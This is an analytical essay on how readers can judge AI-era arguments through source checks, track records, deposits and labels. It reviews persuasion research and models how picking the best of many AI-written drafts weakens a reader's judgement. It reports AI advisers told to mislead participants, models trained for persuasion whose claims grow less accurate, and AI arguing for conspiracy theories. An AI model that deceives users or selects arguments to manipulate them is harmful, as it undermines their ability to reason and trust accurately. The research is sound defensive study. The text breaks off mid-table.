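Most people who try to change minds don't volunteer to have their record scored, as forecasters do. *Design Sketches* (2025), from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, proposes a tool that would score public figures whether or not they agreed to it. The tool would collect a person's past statements, pick out and date specific claims, and sort them into factual claims, predictions and promises. A language model would then check the factual claims against primary sources, the predictions against later events, and the promises against what the person did. Readers would see a separate rating for each type of claim, perhaps with a warning that the person is reliable on one subject but overpromises on another, and could inspect the reasoning behind each rating.

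Forethought estimates that assessing one person could cost anything from a few cents to hundreds of dollars. Checking a claim might take a language model thousands of tokens, the word fragments companies use to price the model's use, and a meaningful record might need between hundreds and tens of thousands of claims. The cost per person falls as more people use the same assessment, so a $100 assessment used by 10,000 people costs one cent each.

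Scoring raises the harder problems. When a claim is vague, Forethought would average over its plausible readings. Some people delete predictions that turned out wrong or make only safe, dull claims, so the tool would also track deletions and how interesting a person's claims are. Where people dispute the right answer, Forethought's best guess is to mark the claim as controversial or let users choose which sources to trust. Letting users choose works poorly for moral disagreement, because each user would then see high ratings for whoever agrees with the sources she already trusts. Unreliable people also have strong reasons to attack the tool, build rivals to it or sue, so Forethought thinks its methods must be open to inspection.

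Forethought's other proposal, provenance tracing, scores claims rather than people. Software would split a document into single claims and label each as new or borrowed, and as a factual claim or an opinion. It would then follow the citations back to the original data or judgement and score each link for the source's quality and conflicts of interest. It would also look for groups of authors who cite each other in circles. A reader who found the same statistic in forty essays could discover that all forty took it from one pamphlet, and would then count it once. AI systems that gave no sources would get little credit, which might encourage their makers to build systems that cite their sources.

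Forethought sees no obvious technical obstacle, but warns that errors would accumulate along the chain. If the software judged each link correctly 95% of the time, it would get all ten links of a ten-link chain right only about 60% of the time. The system would also be hard to start, because it works best when it covers nearly everything. And it could check only part of a moral argument. In Aristotle's case for slavery, it could show how little evidence supported the factual premise, but it could only record the moral premise as an opinion.

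### Does accuracy about facts carry over to values?

A good score shows that Ann is usually right about claims that someone can check, but a reader in a long reflection may want her advice on whether people who don't yet exist matter as much as people alive today.

Part of Ann's record applies directly to moral arguments, because they rely on facts. In Forethought's *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* (2024), Lukas Finnveden lists several ways good forecasting and analysis would help moral deliberation. They could show what would happen if people followed a principle, predict which ways of deliberating will go wrong, and uncover the factual causes of moral disagreement. Alexander, in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, suggests that an AI asked how to vote should describe the likely results of each candidate's victory and then discuss with the voter which she prefers. Both uses leave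 the moral judgement to the user, so they need only the kind of accuracy that the score measured.

In an earlier piece, *Project ideas*, Finnveden more ambitiously proposes finding methods of reasoning that work on questions with ground truth and then applying them to questions without it. One of his examples is an AI system trained to point out arguments that persuade people equally well whether their conclusions are true or false. He thinks such advice would also help with philosophy, presumably because a misleading kind of argument is still misleading when the subject changes. This research is easier with AI systems than with people, since experimenters can control what a system has seen and test it on questions that are new to it. Shulman's plan to pick the AI system that reasons best about checkable questions also relies on this skill carrying over to questions that can't be checked.

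But skill often fails to carry over even from one kind of forecast to another. A conditional question asks how likely one thing is if another happens, such as a stock market crash if a certain party wins an election. Alexander reports that when the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems in about late 2025, they did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. Top human and AI forecasters have also underestimated AI progress year after year. In the summer of 2026 they gave a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Problem, one of a few famous math problems, within the year, and AI has since solved one. Moral questions are presumably further from ordinary forecasting than conditional questions or questions about AI progress.

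Researchers can measure such losses when answers exist. The institute is testing AI forecasts of cause and effect in *Freeciv*, a strategy game that anyone can replay from a saved position with one thing changed. Nobody can check a moral judgement this way. The nearest equivalent might be to train an AI system only on texts from before 1700 and see whether it comes to reject slavery. Success would be encouraging, but it would only show that the system can find moral errors people have already corrected, and the errors that matter most to a long reflection are those nobody has noticed.

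Motives are a bigger problem than skill, because a score measures honesty only where a lie would be discovered. Suppose that of 100 advisers, 50 are honest and careful, 20 are careless, and 30 want to spread a moral doctrine and are skilled enough to stay accurate on everything checkable. A long record will expose the careless ones. Of the remaining 80, 50 are honest and careful, so a good record should raise a reader's confidence that an adviser is one of them from 50% to about 63%. More accurate predictions won't raise it further, because the doctrinaire advisers make them too. A bad record is more informative, because readers have good reason to doubt someone on matters they can't check if he is often wrong or dishonest about matters they can.

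Some tests can detect bias in moral advice without settling any moral question. Forethought's *Design Sketches* describes flip tests, in which an evaluator gives an AI system two scenarios that are identical except for which organisation or ideology holds a position. If the system's verdict changes with the name, it is biased. Evaluators could also look for systems that tell different audiences contradictory things, as Finnveden recommends. An adviser who always gives the same mistaken answer would pass these tests, but one who adjusts his moral advice to suit his employer would pass only if he always hid it.

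### Deposits and liability

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, has suggested making persuaders pay for the harm they do. In an exchange with Dai about a future full of AI-written messages, he imagined ignoring messages from random strangers. People who wanted his attention would normally have to put down a deposit, or accept legal liability, for effects he would judge harmful on reflection. He compared this to how people now expect someone to be liable for the safety of the machines and buildings around them.

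The threat can work even when the reader rarely catches the persuader. Suppose a persuader gains $1,000 each time he manipulates a reader, and she or her advisers later discover it 5% of the time. He will lose money on average if

chance of discovery × deposit > gain

which here means a deposit of more than $20,000. At that price few manipulators would bother, but the deposit also burdens honest people. If arbiters wrongly find 1% of honest messages manipulative, each message costs its sender $200 on average, and anyone who can't raise $20,000 can't send one at all.

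The scheme depends on someone eventually recognising the harm, which is plausible for fraud because the victim notices that her money has gone. Dai asked about an AI system that imitates an ordinary conversation about ethics while steering it toward a conclusion chosen in advance. The false step might be a philosophical one that neither the reader nor her own AI could detect. The chance of discovery would then be close to zero, and no affordable deposit would be large enough. Letting the reader be the judge is also a problem, because if the manipulation works, she holds the view the persuader wanted and, on reflection, is grateful to him.

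Christiano answered that he had been thinking of attacks on people going about ordinary business, and that he hoped people would put off most moral deliberation until a dangerous period of rapid change was over. For deliberation, he thought it more natural for people to tell their AI systems not to treat untrusted messages as evidence about what is good. This rule judges messages by their source, so following it requires knowing whom to trust. Deposits could still support the rule indirectly if people lost them for lying about facts, forging identities or failing to disclose payments, all of which an arbiter could establish.

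### Why a better persuader doesn't raise the cost

A reader can verify a signature, score a prediction and check a deposit without reading the argument, so the argument can't sway her during these checks. Verifying a signature takes a fraction of a second, however persuasive the message is. Scoring a prediction means comparing it with what happened, which eloquence doesn't change, and the size of a deposit doesn't depend on the sender's charm. But a skilled persuader can make the argument itself longer and subtler until checking it takes more time than she has.

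This protection is limited because people, or AI systems that imitate their judgement, make some of the decisions. A persuader could talk an employee of a certificate authority into issuing a false certificate, or sway whoever decides if a vague prediction came true or who should get a deposit. Source checks are therefore most robust when they leave little to anyone's discretion, which favours signatures and numerical forecasts over ratings of vague public statements. Attackers can also use technical skill to defeat these checks, as the forged camera credential shows, and AI systems are rapidly becoming better at attacking software.

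Even a perfect check of an author's identity and record doesn't protect a reader who reads the argument anyway. She may lower her guard because Ann has an authenticated identity and a good score.

### What the checks cost newcomers

An honest newcomer starts with no record. Suppose a reader thinks he is equally likely to be a source who is right 80% of the time or one who guesses and is right half the time. If he makes ten checkable claims and gets eight right, she should be 87% confident that he is the better kind of source. If he gets sixteen right out of twenty, she should be 98% confident. An economist who makes short-term predictions can fairly easily make twenty checkable claims, but a moral philosopher who makes no predictions can't build a record this way.

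Judging arguments by their source would have counted against many moral reformers. If readers two centuries ago had ranked arguments about slavery by their authors' standing, they would have put Aristotle near the top and people who had been enslaved near the bottom. Signatures can also expose people who need to stay anonymous. Masnick (2026), in *How AI Watermark Mandates Could Unmask Journalists Who Never Touched AI*, relays a scenario from the human rights group WITNESS. A documentary filmmaker uses software that supports C2PA because her distributors require it, and she entered her name when she installed it. When she sends footage of corporate wrongdoing to a reporter, the footage's credentials could reveal who she is. Personhood credentials would serve her better, because they prove that she is a real person without revealing which one, but readers couldn't take her existing reputation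 into account while she stayed anonymous.

Records may also build too slowly to be useful. If AI transforms science and politics within a few years, people will need to know whom to trust before most sources have had time to prove themselves. Human records grow slowly. The annual State of AI Report has graded only 69 of its forecasts from 2018 to 2025, with 33 correct, 13 partly correct and 23 wrong. That record is unusually honest, but it is too short to distinguish a good forecaster from a slightly better one.

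AI systems can build records much faster. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?*, ForecastBench holds a new round every two weeks and scores the answers automatically. A new system typically has a preliminary ranking after about ten days and a place on the main leaderboard after fifty. This weakens the objection for AI sources, but a ten-day ranking covers only questions that resolved within ten days. Finnveden's idea of training AI systems on text sorted by date could help researchers score longer-range predictions. For example, they could immediately score thirty-year predictions from a system that had read nothing written after 1990. However, companies replace their models every few months, so readers must either wait for the new model's record or assume that the new model is as reliable as the last one.

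A long reflection lasting centuries would give even humans time to build track records, but the reputations people bring into it may date from the hurried period that preceded it. Finnveden points out that trust builds slowly, so an institution that fills a niche first may gain a "semi-permanent advantage" over its competitors. Readers consult the source with the longest record, that record grows, and a newcomer that is slightly more accurate can't easily prove that it is.

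Finnveden sees this as a reason to start good institutions soon. He adds that people may accept a method more readily before they know which side it will favour, because afterwards they will be tempted to call it unreliable whenever it contradicts them. Alexander gives himself as an example. He asked two AI forecasters how likely the United States and China were to sign a verified treaty to slow down AI, a cause his own movement was backing heavily. They gave 1% and 2.2%, and he decided the question was probably outside what they were good at. He may have been right, given how badly forecasters do on AI, but he noticed that he had rejected their advice the first time it seriously challenged his worldview.

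An early lead helps whoever gets it, including an institution that is careless about ethics or that later changes hands. Finnveden (2024) recommends spreading the job of verification among many organisations with different political affiliations, so that nearly everyone can find a competent one to trust. This would make it easier to challenge an incumbent's reputation for factual accuracy, as do open contests such as ForecastBench, which ranks a small startup's system alongside Google's. A reputation for moral wisdom would be harder to challenge, because there is no similar contest in which a newcomer could show better judgement.

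## What readers do with information about the source

A signature or a track record protects a reader only if she notices it and gives it the right weight. Since the Second World War, psychologists have tested how people treat information about a speaker, and in 2026 several teams ran similar tests with AI systems as authors, advisers and judges.

### Expert names and involved listeners

*Personal Involvement as a Determinant of Argument-Based Persuasion* (Petty, Cacioppo and Goldman, 1981) reports an experiment in which 145 students at the University of Missouri heard a recording arguing that students should have to pass a comprehensive exam to graduate. Half believed that the exam might start the following year, and half that it might start in ten years, after they had left. Half believed that the argument came from a national commission chaired by a Princeton professor, and half that it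 came from a class at a local high school. Some heard strong arguments that cited data, for instance that such exams had reversed a decline in test scores at other universities. Others heard weak arguments that relied on opinion and anecdote, such as a friend of the author's who had taken such an exam and now had a prestigious academic job.

The students then rated the proposal. The table gives the average effect of a better source and of better arguments on their ratings, roughly in standard deviations.

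| When the exam might start | Commission instead of school class | Strong instead of weak arguments |
|---|---|---|
| Next year | 0.1 | 1.1 |
| In ten years | 0.7 | 0.3 |

Students who might have to take the exam judged the arguments and almost ignored who had made them, which is roughly the right approach under screening off for someone who can judge an argument herself. Students the exam would never affect relied on the source, a sensible way to save effort, since the commission presumably knew more about exams than the school class did. The involved students may have paid too little attention to the source, like the students who trusted a junk email's figures about an energy drink.

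The experiment covered one topic on one campus, with about 18 students for each combination of conditions. Still, delaying the exam by ten years was enough to make students rely on the speaker's name, and a long reflection would mostly concern people who will live long after its participants are dead. But people who volunteer for it presumably care more about its questions than these students did about someone else's exam.

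Even people who care about the content sometimes rely on the author's name. In *Nobel and Novice* (2022), Jürgen Huber and colleagues tested whether peer reviewers judge a paper on its content, as their job requires. They invited more than 3,300 researchers to review a finance paper by a Nobel laureate and a little-known early-career researcher. Some invitees saw only the laureate's name, some only the junior author's, and some no name. Among those who wrote reviews, 23% recommended rejection under the laureate's name, 48% with no name and 65% under the junior author's name.

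Reviewers have some reason to consider the name, because they can't redo every calculation and a laureate has a reputation to lose. But they had the whole paper to judge, and a gap of 42 percentage points suggests they relied on the name too much. The experiment can't show which group judged best, because nobody knows whether the paper deserved rejection. Invitees were also more likely to agree to review when they saw the laureate's name, so the groups may have differed a little.

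### Remembering the claim and forgetting the speaker

A reader who discounts a claim because of its source must remember the source for as long as she remembers the claim. During the Second World War, the psychologist Carl Hovland and colleagues showed American soldiers an army propaganda film and found that it had changed their opinions more after nine weeks than after five days. They called this delayed gain the sleeper effect, and first suggested that it occurs because people forget an untrustworthy source sooner than its message.

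*The Sleeper Effect in Persuasion* (Kumkale and Albarracín, 2004) combined 72 data sets on whether discredited messages become more persuasive over time. In a typical study, students read a message and learned something that cast doubt on it, usually that the author was unreliable. The researchers measured their opinions straight away and again later, on average after 18 days. Over that time, agreement with messages from credible sources fell by 0.21 standard deviations, while agreement with discredited messages rose by 0.08. But agreement also rose by 0.08 among people who had read no message. On average, then, discredited messages did not gain influence. They kept the small influence they had at the start, while credible messages lost some of theirs, so the source came to make less difference to readers' opinions.

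Agreement did rise over time, but only when the arguments were persuasive and the warning was strong enough to cancel their effect at first. The rise was larger when the warning came after the message and when readers were able and motivated to think about what they read. In a 1978 experiment by Charles Gruder and colleagues, a disclaimer completely cancelled the initial effect of a message about the four-day working week, but agreement had risen by 0.44 standard deviations by the follow-up. With a second message, about traffic rules, the disclaimer only partly cancelled the initial effect, and agreement did not rise later.

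These conditions closely fit a careful participant in a long reflection, which is worrying. She reads an argument attentively, finds it strong, and then learns that it came from someone who wanted to manipulate her. She rejects it, but some weeks later it seems more plausible again.

Forgetting is probably not the whole explanation. Hovland and Walter Weiss found that people could often still name the untrustworthy source at the follow-up when asked. They concluded that people thinking about the topic no longer thought of who had spoken. If so, a reminder should help. In a 1953 experiment, Herbert Kelman and Hovland reminded some participants of the untrustworthy speaker just before the second measurement. Their agreement fell by 0.21 standard deviations, while agreement among those without a reminder rose by 0.11. Chance could explain either change alone, but the theory predicts their direction.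 An archive could provide the same kind of reminder by showing the author's name and any warnings each time a reader returned to an argument.

It is unclear how far this evidence applies to a long reflection. In the typical study, only 27 people read the discredited message, too few to detect a small effect reliably. The length of the delay made no clear difference, but most delays lasted weeks rather than years. Over centuries, a different kind of forgetting might matter more. Most people would inherit their conclusions from predecessors, who might leave out the warnings that once came with those conclusions.

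A reader's judgment of the argument can also fade. Albarracín, Kumkale and Poyner-Del Vento (2017), in *How people can become persuaded by weak messages presented by credible communicators*, showed 215 students advertisements for an invented student party. Some saw credible candidates with weak policies, such as installing cameras to show students the length of the queue in the registrar's office. Others saw candidates who lacked credibility but had strong policies, such as higher pay for students on work-study programs. After giving their opinions, the students answered questions that directed their attention to either the candidates or the policies.

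About 45 minutes later, students who had focused on the candidates had become more favorable to the credible party with weak policies, while those who had focused on the policies had become more favorable to the other party. The same pattern appeared in an experiment with a different topic and a two-week delay. So a reader who notices that a respected philosopher has made a bad argument may later remember mainly that the philosopher held the view. Examining the argument protects her only while she remembers what she found, so she would do well to write down who made the argument and what was wrong with it.

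### Human and AI labels

The simplest source information is a label stating whether a person or an AI system wrote something. Nahar, Tripto and colleagues (2026), in *Label Over Logic*, asked 505 American adults to rate the logic of 32 short comments on news stories from 1 to 5. Half the comments contained a fallacy. One example was that Nepalese people should go on fearing snakes because they always had. The experimenters told one group that people had written the comments and another that AI had. They told two more groups that people and AI had worked together, with the person in the lead for one group and the AI for the other. They told the last group nothing about who wrote the comments.

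| Label | Average rating of fallacious comments |
|---|---|
| None | 2.40 |
| AI | 2.53 |
| AI with human assistance | 2.59 |
| Human | 3.35 |
| Human with AI assistance | 3.37 |

Sound comments scored about 3.8 whatever the label. Participants who saw no label rated fallacies about 1.4 points lower than sound comments. The gap was only about 0.5 points among those who believed a person had written the comments, a reduction of roughly two-thirds. Participants in the two groups with a person in the lead also finished about three minutes sooner and were just as confident in their ratings as the other groups with labels.

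The participants clearly overused source information, because a fallacy is equally bad whoever commits it and they had everything they needed to find it. The setting was somewhat artificial, since each participant saw the same label on every comment and far more fallacies than in ordinary reading. The comments were also short and the topics fairly neutral, so it is hard to know whether labels matter more or less in a long argument on a subject people care about.

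Nahar and colleagues gave the same comments and labels to three language models, GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5. No model's ratings differed significantly between any two labels. But all three distinguished sound comments from fallacious ones less sharply than people who saw no label. Gemini rated sound comments 1.24 points higher, and the other two rated them about 0.7 points higher. The models were also more confident than the people. Hasty generalisations misled people most easily, while appeals to nature and tradition, which are common in moral argument, misled the models most easily. Newer models may do better on logic. Other researchers have found that models do respond to labels when they rate trustworthiness, so impartiality about labels may depend on the task.

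Policymakers have proposed labels on AI-generated content partly to make readers more careful. In *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects* (2026), Isabel Gallegos and colleagues gave 1,601 Americans AI-written messages about public policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. They told some participants that an expert AI model had written the message, told others that a human policy expert had, and told the rest nothing about the source. About 95% of those who saw a label believed it. The messages moved opinions by nearly 10 percentage points on average, and the labels did not significantly change this or how accurate people thought the messages were.

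The two results are more compatible than they first appear. In the fallacy experiment, too, the AI label gave about the same results as no label, and none of the labels affected the ratings of sound comments. The human label, however, made people less careful with bad reasoning. A persuader who must label his AI-written messages therefore loses little, while one who can pass them off as human work may gain a good deal if they contain bad logic.

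Ignoring an AI label may be reasonable, because the label carries no information about how reliable the system is or what its operator wants. A reader would learn much more from a label stating that an AI had tried a thousand versions of a message and kept the one that changed the most minds.

Rządeczka, Wodziński and colleagues (2026), in *Intellectual Humility as a Cognitive Filter for AI-Generated Health Misinformation*, let people form their own beliefs about the source. Each of 99 students at a Polish university read one AI-written conversation with advice on exercise and mental health. A third read accurate advice and rated its credibility 5.30 out of 7. Another third read moderately pseudoscientific advice, for example that exercise "detoxifies the brain", and rated it 3.73. The rest read wilder claims, such as that contracting muscles generate electromagnetic fields that realign neural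 pathways, and rated them 3.36, not significantly lower than the second group's rating.

After the ratings, the students said who they thought had created the conversation. About 62% correctly thought an AI was involved, 28% thought both speakers were human, and 10% were unsure. These groups gave average credibility ratings of 4.11, 4.18 and 4.10 respectively. Rządeczka and colleagues infer that people judge what a message claims separately from who wrote it, and that teaching people to detect AI will not protect them much from misinformation.

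The study is too weak to support that conclusion. The question about authorship came after the ratings, so many students may not have considered who wrote the conversation until then. Only 28 students thought that both speakers were human, so the study could easily have missed a difference of half a point. It is better evidence that people can sometimes judge content without help from the source. The students noticed that something was wrong with the pseudoscience, and those who were more willing to admit that their own views on health might be mistaken marked it down more, but did not mark down the accurate advice. However, the false claims, such as the one about electromagnetic muscles, were fairly crude, and a skilled persuader would leave such claims out.

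### Guessing the author from the text

Readers who have no label still form a picture of the author from the writing. In Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues' *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (2026), 1,501 British adults wrote paragraphs giving their opinions on political issues. An AI system then wrote its own version of each opinion, which the writer could edit to match their views. The writers changed only 23% of these versions and preferred the AI version to their own in 63% of cases.

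About 10,000 other people rated the paragraphs without knowing which ones AI had helped write. They rated the same writers 7.8 points more confident on a 100-point scale when the writers had AI assistance, and rated their paragraphs 23.4 points more informative. The odds that a reader would place a writer in a higher category of education were about five times as great with AI assistance. In further tests, 8,798 new readers trusted the AI-assisted writers more, and AI writing was more persuasive when it distorted the picture of the writer more.

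These readers were using source information, but it was misleading, because the writers had not become better educated or better informed between one paragraph and the next. The two defenses are therefore less separate in practice than in theory, because a reader who thinks she is judging the author may be responding to features of the text that a persuader controls. Only evidence from outside the text, such as a verified name with a scored record, avoids this problem. Most of the effect on readers came without any intention to deceive, and a system designed to make its user seem trustworthy could presumably do more.

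### Advisers who are always wrong

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) examines whether people use an adviser's record when it is directly available to them. Participants answered 30 questions about physics, probability, logic and general facts, each with two possible answers. They then discussed five of these questions in short online chats with an adviser, which was an AI system except in part of the last experiment. The experimenters told the adviser which answer to argue for. In the first four chats, this was the correct answer every time, half the time or never. In the fifth, the adviser always disagreed with the participant. Some participants learned the correct answer after each chat, and others got no feedback.

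The table gives the share of participants who accepted the adviser's answer to the fifth question.

| Adviser | Feedback | Participant's confidence before the chat | Participants | Adviser right four times | Right twice | Wrong four times |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | Yes | Low | 123 | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| AI | No | Low | 128 | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| AI | Yes | High, and correct | 106 | 67% | – | 21% |
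| AI | No | High, and correct | 97 | 38% | – | 48% |
| AI | Yes | High | 140 | 90% | 55% | – |
| Person | Yes | High | 123 | 51% | 45% | – |

With feedback, people did use the record, but not enough. In the first row, 61% accepted the advice of a system that had just been wrong four times in a row. About 40% would have changed their answers by chance because they had been so unsure, but four straight errors should have pushed the figure below that. When a question has only two answers, an adviser who is always wrong is as useful as one who is always right, because the reader can choose the opposite.

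The third row is the most troubling for anyone who relies on track records. These participants were on average 95% sure of the right answer, yet two-thirds of those whose adviser had a perfect record gave up that answer on its advice. Trusting the adviser was sensible, because feedback on the first four questions had shown them that it was right every time, while their own confident answers were right only twice. Their trust misled them because the experimenters then switched the adviser to a false answer, as a captured source might switch after years of good advice.

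Without feedback, participants whose adviser had been wrong every time accepted its last answer about as often as those whose adviser had always been right, and the difference was not significant. They could still partly tell true answers from false ones. In the experiment behind the third and fourth rows, when the AI disagreed with participants without feedback during the first four chats, they accepted 81% of the true answers it argued for and only 48% of the false ones. Examining the content gave them some protection on questions where they felt sure. But they did not seem to conclude from the arguments they had resisted that the adviser was unreliable, and they relied on it just as much the next time.

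Moral questions resemble the rows without feedback. People also trust AI from the start. In the last experiment, AI advisers won 83% of their first disagreements and human advisers won 50%, before either had any record. Nearly all participants who talked to the AI recognised it as one without being told. Later, a good record helped the AI much more than it helped human advisers, for whom the difference between 51% and 45% was not significant. Participants either ignored the human advisers' records or found those advisers' arguments too weak for the records to matter.

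Most of the participants were students at one American university, the chats lasted only a minute or so, and the questions were puzzles that few people have deep convictions about. People may hold their moral views more firmly. A user who spends years with the same assistant might also learn its weaknesses, if she had some way to discover its mistakes.

The participants were poor at telling why an adviser was wrong. After feedback had exposed four of the AI's errors, they rated accidental error and deliberate deception as almost equally likely (5.7 and 5.9 on a seven-point scale), although the experimenters had instructed the AI to mislead them. The distinction matters a great deal to a reader deciding what to value, because a careless adviser's mistakes point in different directions and partly cancel out over many questions, while a manipulator's all push her the same way.

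## What happens to a reader's judgement when arguments are selected to persuade

The reader in the earlier example should raise her credence in a claim from 20% to 50% when she meets a convincing argument for it, because arguments convince her 80% of the time when their conclusions are true and 20% of the time when they are false. A persuader with an AI system can write as many arguments as he likes and send her only one that convinces.

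### The best of ten drafts

Suppose a writer drafts ten arguments for the same claim, finds out which ones would convince a reader, and sends her one of those. He fails only if all ten would fail. If the claim is true, each draft has a 20% chance of failing, so all ten fail about once in ten million attempts. If the claim is false, each draft has an 80% chance of failing, so all ten fail about 11% of the time (0.8^10). He therefore convinces her almost every time if the claim is true and 89% of the time if it is false. The likelihood ratio drops from 4 to 1.12, so a convincing argument should raise her confidence in the claim from 20% to only about 22%.

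Out of 100 claims, 20 of them true, the reader used to end up believing 16 true ones and 16 false ones. Now that the writer sends her only the arguments that will persuade her, she believes all 20 true ones and about 71 of the false ones. Her judgement is as good as before, and she would still see through 80% of the bad arguments he writes, but he doesn't send her those. She receives only the bad arguments whose flaws she misses, so she can't tell from what she reads that anything has changed.

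For n drafts, let p be the chance that an argument for a true claim convinces her and q the chance that an argument for a false claim does. Then

likelihood ratio = [1 − (1 − p)ⁿ] / [1 − (1 − q)ⁿ]

| Drafts | He succeeds if the claim is true | He succeeds if it is false | Likelihood ratio | Her probability should become |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 20% | 4 | 50% |
| 2 | 96% | 36% | 2.67 | 40% |
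| 5 | almost 100% | 67% | 1.49 | 27% |
| 10 | almost 100% | 89% | 1.12 | 22% |
| 20 | almost 100% | 99% | 1.01 | 20% |

The ratio approaches 1 but never falls below it, so a convincing argument is never evidence against its conclusion, but it soon provides almost no evidence for it. Alexander recommended ignoring convincing arguments in this situation.

Becoming a better judge helps her less than she might hope. Suppose she trains until arguments for true claims convince her 95% of the time and arguments for false ones only 5%. A single unselected argument that convinces her should now raise her confidence to 83%, but the best of ten should raise it only to 38%. To fool her 89% of the time, the persuader now needs about 44 drafts, up from ten before her training. He can therefore offset a fourfold cut in her errors, which may have taken her years, by writing about four times as many drafts,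 which takes an AI system almost no compute.

### What the number of drafts is worth

A reader who doesn't know about the other nine drafts will go from 20% to 50% when she should go to only 22%. Knowing the number of drafts lets her correct this mistake, but it doesn't restore the information that selection removed, so she ends up roughly where she started. To recover that information, she needs to see all ten drafts. About eight would convince her if the claim were true, and about two if it were false. Each success multiplies her odds by 4 and each failure divides them by 4, so eight successes should take her to 99.9%, while two should leave the claim less than one chance in 10,000.

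A reader usually has to guess how many drafts an author wrote. If she thinks it equally likely that the author wrote one draft or picked the best of ten, a convincing argument should bring her confidence in its conclusion to 29%. An honest author who wrote only one draft loses credibility because others pick from many, so he has a reason to prove how he worked. Medical researchers face the same problem with unpublished trials, and they register trials in advance so that others can count the ones that are never published. A register of drafts would be much easier to evade, because anyone can generate drafts privately with an AI system and publish only the one they choose.

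A reader can't tell from an argument how many drafts it was selected from. So even if she judges arguments only by their content, she needs some information about the source to know how far to trust her own conviction.

Hearing both sides restores less of the reader's judgement than one might expect. Suppose an opponent also writes ten drafts, for the opposite conclusion, and sends her one that works. The side that is right almost always convinces her, and the other side does so 89% of the time. When both convince her, she has learned nothing about which is right. In the other 11% of cases, only one side convinces her, and she can be almost certain that it is right. If each side had written only one draft, then 68% of the time exactly one of the two would have convinced her, and that one would have been right 16 times out of 17.

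### When selection does less damage

The formula assumes that the drafts are independent, meaning that once we know whether the claim is true, the failure of one draft doesn't change the chances of the next. Real drafts often share an idea. If all ten paraphrase one argument, they succeed or fail together, the ratio stays at 4, and the persuader gains nothing. He needs drafts different enough to test different weaknesses in her judgement.

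The formula also wrongly implies that enough drafts will convince her of anything. No number of drafts will persuade a competent adult that seven is even. If a quarter of false claims can never be made convincing, the likelihood ratio never falls below 1.33, and a convincing argument should always raise her confidence in a claim to at least 25%. This protection depends on the subject. A driver with a gauge can rule out many false claims about brake pads, but few moral claims are so plainly false that no argument could make them tempting, and people have accepted even the worst of them.

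Finally, the persuader has to know which draft will work. He can't normally test ten drafts on the reader herself, because she would remember the earlier ones. He can test them on people like her, or train a model to predict her reaction, but if his predictions are no better than chance, he is in effect choosing a draft at random. How much selection weakens her judgement therefore depends on how well he can predict what will persuade her, and on how much the drafts differ.

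In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Kobi Hackenburg and others had a language model write at least twelve replies at each turn of a conversation. A second model, trained on earlier conversations, picked the reply it predicted would shift the person's opinion most. This was one of several methods they tested on 19 language models, in conversations with 76,977 people about 707 political issues. According to the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems, training models to persuade made them up to 51% more persuasive, and choosing the right instructions made them up to 27% more persuasive. Tailoring messages to the individual and using larger models mattered less.

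Even a 51% gain is much smaller than the formula gives for twelve independent drafts, which would raise the persuader's success with false claims from 20% to 93%. The comparison is rough, because the experiments measured shifts in opinion and not whether people ended up convinced. But the smaller gain is consistent with one model's replies being much alike and the predictions being imperfect. Worse, the methods that made the models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate, as Hackenburg's team found by checking 466,769 of them. Nobody had asked the models to lie more, so some of the loss of accuracy seems to be a side effect of optimizing for persuasion.

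### AI against expert persuaders

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with people who persuade professionally or competitively. Its four preregistered experiments included 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In three of the experiments, each participant rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a persuader, usually for about 14 minutes, then rated it again. Nobody told participants whether the persuader was a person or an AI system. The table shows how much each group of human persuaders changed opinions, compared with a neutral chat about something else, and how much more the AI systems changed them.

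| Human persuaders | Their effect, in points | AI's lead, in points |
|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary people | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of the same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The researchers tried to give the debaters every advantage. All had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and they chose the topics, had three weeks' notice and could win £1,000. Their coaching consisted of eight hours with a tool that showed them what the AI would have written in their place. They improved by about one point, which was too little to distinguish from chance. None of the 275 individual persuaders did reliably better than AI.

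The AI's advantage seems to come from volume. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When the researchers limited the AI to the debaters' length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters, and its factual claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of checkable claims accounted for 89% of the differences in persuasiveness. The number of accurate claims accounted for only 75%, which suggests that false claims also persuaded people.

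This is a correlation between group averages, and persuaders who make more claims also differ in other ways, so it can't prove that the claims caused the persuasion. Hackenburg and colleagues offer several explanations. Each claim might add a little, or people might treat a long list of claims as a sign of a strong case. A long list also makes it more likely that a reader sees a claim that happens to persuade her. In that case, selection happens within a single conversation, because the persuader can try many claims without having to predict which one will work.

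Participants did badly at separating true claims from false ones. The share of a persuader's claims that were false was almost uncorrelated (0.05) with participants' suspicion that their partner had lied, and false claims were linked as strongly as true ones to the feeling of having learned a lot. Participants had little chance to do better, because 37 claims in 14 minutes left about 23 seconds for each one, including the time to read messages and write replies. People in a long reflection could take weeks over an argument, which would remove the pressure of a live conversation. But an AI system can also write ten thousand claims instead of 37, and then weeks would leave them about as little time for each claim as the participants had.

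### Does the truth have an advantage?

If persuaders on both sides can write as much as they like, a reader's best hope is that better arguments exist for true conclusions. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) tested this with 3,996 Americans in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, such as that the government sprays chemicals from planes to control behaviour. An AI system then argued for the theory with some participants and against it with others. A separate fact-check rated 91% of the theories false, so an AI arguing against one was nearly always defending the true conclusion.

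The table shows the average change in belief on a scale from 0 to 100, and the share of the AI's factual claims that were false when it argued for the theory.

| AI system | Change after arguing for the theory | Change after arguing against it | False claims when arguing for it |
|---|---|---|---|
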